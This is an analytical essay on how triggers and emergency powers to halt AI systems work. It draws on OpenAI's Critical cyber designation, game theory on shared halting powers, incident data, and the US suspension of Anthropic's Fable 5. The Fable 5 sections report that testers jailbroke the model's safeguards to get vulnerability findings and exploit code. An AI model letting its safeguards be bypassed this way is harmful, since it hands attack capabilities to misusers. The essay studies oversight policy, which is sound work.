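On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the model the company's first at that level. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.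 Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would have the model's full cyber capabilities.

One reading is that the trigger worked as written. OpenAI acted on suspicion without waiting for proof, and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter controls. It then publicly gave its product its most serious risk label and withheld the functions that led to it. The two-day gap between designation and release is also a little misleading, because the company had been strengthening its controls since at least 7 August, nearly four weeks before the release.

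The other reading is that OpenAI met the trigger's requirements too easily. It wrote the threshold, tested the model, specified the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. In August it was also rewriting the framework. Outsiders had two days to examine a finding that the company had spent weeks on. Reaching this level had once meant halting development until new safeguards existed, but within a month it came to mean releasing a product with some functions turned off.

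Restricting the public version reduces the danger of misuse but leaves the capability in the model, and people may find a way round the restrictions, as they did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Restrictions on customers also don't apply to agents that OpenAI runs itself, and the breach of Hugging Face came from inside the company. The incident that led OpenAI to pause training again in September came less than three weeks after the release. It is unclear whether the research model involved counted as Critical, but the incident suggests that the company's controls during development were still weak. OpenAI seems to have followed the wording of its framework, but that doesn't show that its safeguards were adequate, and no outsider could confirm that they were before the release.

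### Who measures, who can amend and what inaction costs

The five triggers differ in who does the measuring, who can change the rule, and what happens to somebody who fails to act.

| Trigger | Who measures | Who can amend it | What inaction costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | The bank reports and regulators examine | Congress for the duty to act, regulators for most of the ratios | An official inquiry if the insurance fund loses heavily | Obeyed, usually late |
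| Chinese circuit breaker | The exchanges, from a public index | The regulator, overnight | Does not arise, because the halt is automatic | Obeyed, then suspended |
| Go-around rule | Pilots, and flight recorders afterwards | The airline | Usually nothing | Ignored about 97% of the time |
| Anthropic's pause | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Mainly embarrassment | Removed before it required a pause |
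| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | OpenAI | Mainly embarrassment | Obeyed, in OpenAI's own judgment |

Five cases can't prove which of these features matters most, and the triggers also differ in other ways. Closing a bank is permanent, for instance, while a go-around takes a few minutes and some fuel. But good measurement is clearly not enough to make people follow a trigger. Modern airliners record their speed and path in detail, and pilots still land when the rules require a go-around. The recordings help only if a manager reviews them and acts.

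How a trigger is measured matters more when the party measuring it would suffer from the result. A bank can delay admitting that its loans have gone bad, which keeps its reported capital above the threshold for longer, even though regulators send in their own examiners. An AI developer has even more influence over the result, because it both chooses and runs the tests, and there is no agreed way to measure most dangerous capabilities.

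The power to amend a trigger is useful when the trigger is bad. If China's regulator had needed a new law to suspend the circuit breaker, the market might have closed early on many more days. But a developer that can rewrite its own trigger can always change it instead of disobeying it. China's regulator was not trying to escape a halt itself, and it had applied the rule twice before suspending it. Anthropic changed a rule that restricted Anthropic, before anyone could see how the rule worked.

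California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for OpenAI or Anthropic, though a finding that either had broken its own rules would also damage its reputation. A developer may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid the fine by amending a trigger before a model reaches it.

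## Why an option that many hold may never be used

Bank regulators, pilots and AI developers all knew whose job it was to respond when those triggers were met. Lawmakers can instead give many people the power to halt a system, expecting that at least one of them will use it. Under South Korea's informatization act, for example, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown. Perez finds it hard to see how this could work in an emergency, because the power is spread so widely and no organisation is dedicated to using it. Game theory provides one reason to share his doubt.

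### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer can provide something that everyone in a group wants. Suppose that n agencies can each halt a dangerous AI system. Every agency gains b if any of them halts it. An agency that acts loses c, for example through a legal fight with the developer, where c is smaller than b. If two agencies act, both lose c. If none acts, none gains or loses anything.

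A lone agency would act, because b − c is better than nothing. When there are several, an agency should wait if it expects another to act, and act if it expects the others to wait. If the agencies are identical and can't coordinate, the usual prediction is the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Each agency waits with the same probability, q, and none can do better by changing its behaviour. The value of q follows in four steps:

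1. An agency that acts gets b − c for certain.
2. An agency that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 agencies all wait too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). On average it gets b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
3. In equilibrium acting and waiting must be worth the same, or every agency would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b.
4. Therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that all n agencies wait is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

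If acting costs a fifth of what each agency gains from a halt, the results are:

| Agencies | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding agencies makes a missed reversal more likely. An agency will act only if there is a 20% chance that none of the others will, however many others there are. As the group grows, each agency's own chance of acting shrinks towards zero, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 20%.

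The game also has equilibria in which one particular agency always halts the system and the rest always wait, so only one agency bears the burden of acting. But the agencies have to know in advance which of them will act.

In the model, the agencies are identical, decide at the same time without talking to each other, care only about their own gains, and agree that the system is dangerous. Making them less selfish doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Archetti's *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009) finds that it persists even in groups of close relatives, who have a stake in each other's welfare.

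The model makes an odd prediction when some holders would lose more than others by acting. Suppose a developer would lose 40% of b by acting and a regulator only 10%. In the mixed equilibrium, the regulator must wait 40% of the time to keep the developer willing to act, while the developer waits only 10% of the time, so the party with more to lose acts more often. Diekmann tested unequal games of this kind in the 1990s and found instead that the people who lost least by helping usually did most of the helping. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that holders may work out for themselves who should act when one is the obvious candidate.

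### Experiments on group size

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom in which another participant, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

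The victim's chances hardly changed, however. If real groups had behaved like this, with each person deciding independently, nobody would have helped about 15% of the time, whether there was one listener, two or five.

Games played for money give a more hopeful result for large groups. In a 1995 experiment by Axel Franzen, volunteering cost half of what each player gained if anyone volunteered. About 65% of players volunteered in groups of two and about 20% in groups of 101. The model predicts that nobody would volunteer in a group of 101 about half the time, but at a 20% rate at least one person would almost certainly volunteer. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith also found in 2017 that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but cases where nobody volunteered did not become more common.

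In real life, bystanders intervene even more often. Perez cites a 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues that examined security-camera footage of public conflicts and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten.

So people do rely on each other to act, but large groups fail much less often than the model predicts. This is only limited reassurance for AI, because often only two to ten parties will be able to halt a particular system, and halting it could cost each of them a great deal. If acting costs half of b, the chance that nobody acts in the model is already 25% with two holders and 46% with ten. Even if those figures are much too high, five regulators who share a power may be no more reliable than one.

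### The escalator at Davis station

The volunteer's dilemma fits the escalator death near Boston badly, though the case seems like a natural example because riders passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes. Steven McCluskey's shirt got caught and tightened around his throat. Two riders on the adjacent staircase pulled at him briefly before moving on. The Asia Business Daily's *18 Minutes Until 911 Call* reports that more than ten people passed after one man had tried to help.

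Pressing a button takes a second. If the inconvenience to each rider had been 1% as large as the benefit of seeing him freed, then under the model, the chance that ten riders would all do nothing would have been only 0.6%. The riders may have cared less about a stranger than this assumes. But the two who pulled at him evidently wanted to help, and neither pressed the button beside them. They may not have noticed it, or may have thought that only staff could use it.

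After the death, the transit authority told the public that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button at the top or bottom, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to look for the buttons as they approach. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that when the same escalator caught a second rider's clothing on 31 July, the person ahead hit the emergency stop, and the rider escaped with a hand injury.

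The publicity campaign may have made the difference, but two accidents are too few to show that. The first death had been widely reported by then, and in July the person who pressed the button was on the escalator, not passing on the stairs. Still, telling people that they have a power and how to use it takes little effort. An agency head in Seoul who has never requested an emergency shutdown may know as little about the procedure as the riders did about the button.

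### Needing someone else's consent

A halt can fail for the opposite reason, that no holder can act alone. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players* (2002) he argues that change gets harder as the number of these players grows and their preferences move further apart. Adding a player makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing players, because it will accept any change they all accept.

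A deployed AI system keeps running unless someone halts it, so anyone who can veto a halt can keep it running. Suppose each of five agencies has an independent 80% chance of favouring a halt. The chance of a halt is about 33% if all five must agree, but over 99.9% if any one of them can order it and none leaves the job to the others.

Veto players can arise even when no law creates them, for example when different companies control an AI agent's model, software and servers. Perez compares this with Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to cooperate to contain it. One participant later said that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit".

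Telling veto players they have a duty to act won't help if one of them sincerely disagrees. The rules have to let fewer of them decide, or make the halt automatic unless they agree to prevent it, as the snapback mechanism did for sanctions on Iran.

### Waiting for better evidence

Holders may also wait because they aren't sure the system is dangerous. That can be sensible if a second test will be ready tomorrow and little harm will happen before then. Waiting becomes a mistake when holders treat one another's inaction as evidence that the system is safe.

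Latané and Darley tested this in 1968 by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of groups, though the figure would have been about 98% if each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone. Each student apparently saw the other two carry on writing and concluded that the smoke was harmless.

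Regulators could make the same mistake about a developer. The developer knows the most about its model, so regulators may take its failure to halt it as a sign that the model is safe. But the developer may be waiting to see whether any regulator objects. Asking each holder to record its own assessment before seeing anyone else's would help, as would setting a deadline for them to decide with whatever evidence they had.

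### What the incident record shows

Sometimes nobody acts because nobody has clear authority to. Perez's study of AI incidents is the best available attempt to measure how often this happens. He used the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, which listed 1,480 incidents since 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 separately. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, and resolved disagreements between the models by reviewing them himself or applying rules fixed in advance.

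| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something halted the system | 241 |
| A halt was available but nobody used it | 340 |
| A halt was technically possible but nobody had the legal authority to carry it out or demand it | 506 |
| A halt would have needed technology that did not exist | 126 |
| Total | 1,213 |

About 80% of the incidents therefore involved no halt. Most of the halts that did occur came from institutions. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, agencies ordered 58 halts, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cutoffs inside the system accounted for only 32.

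The published results don't show whether a volunteer's dilemma explains any of the 340 unused halts, because they omit how many parties could have acted in each case and why none did. Many of these cases probably involved a single company that preferred to keep its product running.

The 506 cases of missing authority suggest that the law is a bigger obstacle than indecision, but this figure depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content. His rules automatically counted harm from such content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because the main things missing were a duty to take it down and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could call many of these gaps technical. If all 249 were technical, the legal share of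 the 632 absent halts would fall from 80% to about 41%.

It is also hard to distinguish a halt that was available but unused from one that was unavailable. The models' classifications conflicted on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents in which no halt occurred, and Perez's default rule counted the halt as available unless his own review or another rule settled the matter. His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Yet Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to its use in sentencing and allowed that use to continue with some restrictions. One could as easily say that the court had the authority to stop it and chose not to.

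Before Perez resolved their differences, the models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a halt had been feasible. He also checked 24 difficult cases in which they agreed and changed the classification in five. The finding that 80% of incidents had no halt is more robust, since the share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. But it includes incidents in which the system was halted only after the harm was complete. Perez recorded no halt when a security robot ran into a small child at a Californian shopping mall in 2016, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database also leaves out many systems that were stopped before they did any harm.

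The pattern is different for AI agents and other systems that act with little supervision, 32% of which were halted, compared with 18% of the least autonomous systems. In 30 of the 35 cases where a halt was possible but absent, the missing element was technical. Most of these 30 cases involved vehicles and robots. Giving someone clear authority would not have helped without a working way to stop the machine. These numbers are small, and the models' ratings matched less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

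### Naming one duty-holder

The simplest remedy for the volunteer's dilemma is to choose the volunteer in advance. In an experiment published in 1975, Thomas Moriarty had a researcher on a New York beach ask someone sitting nearby to watch his belongings before another researcher walked off with his radio. Of the people who had agreed to keep watch, 95% tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% of those who had only been asked for a light.

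Current AI laws rarely make the responsibility so clear. In South Korea, any central agency may ask another agency, a provider or a user to shut down a system, so the law doesn't settle who should make the request or who should carry it out. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order gave AI security tasks to five officials without putting any of them in charge. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on another's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still operates the underlying model. Perez points out that this can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

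A single duty-holder can be absent, biased or wrong, so there should be a deputy. But with a long line of deputies, people could again leave the decision to others. If everyone knows that the last person in line will act, the earlier ones can choose not to, and the harm continues until the decision reaches that last person. To prevent this, the first person could have a short deadline to either halt the system or record a reason for not halting it.

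Even if one decision-maker is named, others can be allowed to recommend a halt. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Hospitals and banks that use an AI model could have a similar right to recommend a halt. Perez proposes that when such users present credible evidence, the regulator should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He also proposes that they report serious incidents to the regulator and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU Act currently requires them to tell the provider first.

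### Liability for inaction and protection for halting

If several holders have to share the power, the law can change what they expect to gain or lose. Suppose each of the ten agencies in the earlier example lost an additional b whenever nobody acted. In the model, the chance of inaction would fall from 17% to about 8%. Halving the cost of acting would have the same effect.

Under American law, a company can usually challenge an agency's order to shut down its product, but an agency's failure to issue such an order is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. An official who worries about being sued is therefore safer not ordering a shutdown.

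Congress has changed that presumption for chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone may petition the Environmental Protection Agency for certain rules or orders. The agency has 90 days to respond, and the petitioner can sue if it refuses or misses the deadline. A similar petition process for AI would be too slow for a cyberattack, but it could force a decision about a benefits program that was wrongly rejecting claims.

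Liability also has to fall on someone who can stop the system. Perez draws on work by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who warn that a person assigned to oversee a machine may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame without real control. Threatening a hospital's night-shift supervisor with a lawsuit would achieve little if only the developer could shut the model down.

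Protecting people who halt a system in good faith avoids some of these problems. A cloud company that shuts down a customer's servers could be sued for breach of contract, and an employee who switches off a profitable product could lose their job. California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but this protects staff for reporting the danger, not for shutting down the system.

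Laws on drug overdoses provide some evidence that immunity works. Most American states give immunity from certain drug charges to people who call for help during an overdose. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 17 studies of these laws and related laws on overdose treatment, and found a pattern of fewer opioid deaths in states that protected callers. The states that passed such laws may also have differed from the rest in other respects, and immunity can't influence people who haven't heard of it.

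Immunity should depend on reasonable grounds, because otherwise a company could shut down a competitor's agents and claim it was being cautious. London's railway byelaws already use this standard, making it an offence to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Immunity also leaves innocent customers to bear the losses from an honest mistake, so a public fund might have to compensate them.

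### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause reverses the effect of inaction, because the system stops unless whoever wants to keep it acts in time. Proposed processors that need periodic reauthorisation would work the same way.

A sunset clause won't create a volunteer's dilemma among the people who want a profitable system to continue, because the developer gains so much from renewal that it will apply every time. The clause would mostly switch off systems that nobody cared enough to defend. For other systems, it would still make the developer produce evidence and a regulator look at it, even if there has been no incident. That would be useful for slow changes, such as a ministry's growing dependence on software.

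The regulator may still not look closely. American states have the longest experience with sunset laws, which set dates on which agencies close unless legislators renew them. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. Common Cause, which had campaigned for these laws, reported in 1982 that the states had closed roughly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and changed about one in three. Many of the closed agencies were minor boards. The reviews also took a lot of legislators' time, and by 1990 about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

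Legislatures have been more inclined to renew security and emergency powers. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020 when politicians couldn't agree on new terms. Britain's Coronavirus Act required the House of Commons to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers. MPs voted three times and kept the powers each time, first by 330 votes to 24 after about 90 minutes of debate.

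An expiry date can also give someone leverage over an unrelated issue. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held up the renewal bill to force a special session on a proposed law about which toilets transgender people could use. Legislators renewed the board in that session. The renewal of an AI system that hospitals depended on would be just as tempting to use as leverage.

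The default may not even take effect. Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. One reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant reached the end of its 40-year licence in September 2013 and ran for almost five more years before the regulator renewed it. If Congress licensed AI models without an exception to this rule, a model would keep running during a slow review, and its developer would have little reason to speed the review up.

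A sunset clause for AI would therefore need to end permission to run a system if its review isn't finished by its expiry date. Hospitals and other essential users could get one short extension if a named official signed it and explained why. The regulator should also stagger the expiry dates, so that it doesn't have to review every important system in the same month and renew them all for lack of time.

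## How emergency powers to halt AI can be abused

Deadlines, legal immunity and automatic expiry make it more likely that somebody will halt a dangerous system, but they could also help an official halt a safe one to punish the company behind it. In 2026 the US government used two powers against Anthropic, and people still dispute its motives in both cases. It used one to take the company's two newest models offline worldwide, and the other to remove Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems and bar defence contractors from using them in their work for the Pentagon.

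### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also given the government the launch date several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

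On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. At least five other companies called too. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose from a shutdown. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat they did not describe. Anthropic kept the models running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

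In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported or transferred either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export-control statute, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

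Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick's order did not cover, because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) points out that barring them could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

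Anthropic's older models stayed available, which limited the damage. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* cites British lawmakers who pointed out that some hospitals, businesses and research groups had already started using Fable 5. Few of them can have depended on it after three days, though.

### The evidence on each side

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account the next day. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the abilities of Mythos 5. He also said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks thought any bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

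Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). There may have been a third reason, as Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The three reasons are compatible but call for different remedies, since better safeguards on Fable 5 would not keep out someone who had stolen access to Mythos 5.

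Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three it considered less capable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

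If those tests are right, the shutdown took almost nothing away from attackers. But the tests are Anthropic's, and the company had a lot of money at stake. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, agreed that the government had overreacted, but she got the report from Anthropic. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has not published a competing test.

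### The case for the order

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Dilyn Loveless gives the export lawyer's defence that officials should stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. This makes sense when the possible harm is permanent. If Fable 5 had given a hostile government a working attack on a power grid, no later order could have taken it back, whereas a few days without a new chatbot would do much less harm.

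Officials also had some reason for alarm. Anthropic had treated Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was the same model behind a barrier. When a major cloud company reported a hole in that barrier, officials couldn't know at first how serious it was, and Anthropic had declined to pause access while they found out. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz ridicules the evidence and says the supposed jailbreak amounted to the words "fix this code", but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down. He also thinks the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference in an emergency.

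All of this justifies a short halt better than a long one. The claim that other models could do the same things was easy to check, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but Fable 5 stayed off for another two weeks.

The defence also depends on officials having examined the evidence before they acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). But the letter went out about a day after Amazon's call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick.

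### What the law required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. He did not have to consult the public. Kessler testified that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the rules did not require a review, although the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications.

The government never published a legal justification, but Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, showing which provisions Lutnick cited. They fit the order badly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one provision concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's order also covered Canadians and Britons. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

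It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. The regulations count releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its code or parameters. In 2016 the department's export bureau wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's best reply would be that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained about this practice, which is called distillation.

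Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but objects that no standard governed its use. He calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The department had not said how serious a jailbreak must be, who must verify it, or how long a company has to fix it. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. But other developers can't easily tell whether their models have reached a level defined by one company's product. Perez adds that President Trump expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing of new models in his executive order on AI, signed earlier that month.

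Judges had little chance to resolve this. The export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations he had relied on, whether officials had tested rival models against the same standard, and what would get the halted models back into service. Kessler answered very little of this in testimony. The public also doesn't know whether a Chinese group really reached Mythos, or how much each of the three stated reasons contributed to the decision.

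### The terms of the restart

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, presumably because officials could vet its users. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day.

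One condition dealt with the fault. Anthropic trained a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flags harmless coding requests more often.

Other conditions went much further. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also said it would give officials more early access to its most capable models, set up teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

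Many of these promises are sensible, and some continued work that Anthropic had done with government testers for nearly two years. But the company made them while its best products were off, or could be switched off again, and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. No one can know how many it would have made otherwise. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's officially voluntary path for sharing models before release.

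### Whether officials were punishing Anthropic

Officials were angry with the company. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personality clashes had contributed to the shutdown, and that officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour the executive order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the shutdown as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar cyber abilities.

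There is also evidence on the other side. Sacks denied any connection with earlier disputes and said the administration valued Anthropic's technology. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest, as Perez notes. Officials trying to ruin Anthropic would probably not have let it back within three weeks.

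On the public evidence, a hasty mistake by people who already distrusted Anthropic seems at least as likely as deliberate punishment. A written standard would have made it easier to tell which it was, because outsiders could have checked the decision against it.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The earlier dispute left a much fuller public record. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

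Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Within days Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, finding that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

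The Pentagon, like any customer, can stop buying a product it dislikes, and it has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an order during a war. But its designation of Anthropic also restricted what other companies could use. The designation did not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and contractors could still use Claude for business unrelated to their Pentagon work, though they may find it hard to keep the two kinds of work separate.

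Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage by "any person", or an attempt to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
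| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, it followed from the failed contract talks |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model.

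The majority in Washington agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but saw "no causal connection" between the two. They also held that a company can "manipulate" a product without bad intentions, so training restrictions into Claude was enough. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its restrictions.

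Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government continued to use its own version of Claude after the designation. The six-month removal period may partly explain this, but continued use is hard to reconcile with a danger so urgent that the Pentagon could not give Anthropic proper notice first. The majority accepted the urgency because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

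The designation remains in force. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing, if necessary by all its judges, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Full courts seldom agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear this one because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

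### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

Lutnick and Hegseth both relied on permanent laws, so neither needed the president to declare an emergency. The longer history of declared emergencies shows what happens when lawmakers try to limit such powers.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after discovering that four old emergencies, one of them from 1933, were still in force. The Act doesn't define an emergency, but it lets the president declare one, which unlocks special powers in more than 100 other statutes. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses of Congress are supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

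At first Congress could end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. Congress changed the Act to comply in 1985. Since then a president who wants to keep an emergency has needed the support of only 34 of the 100 senators, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

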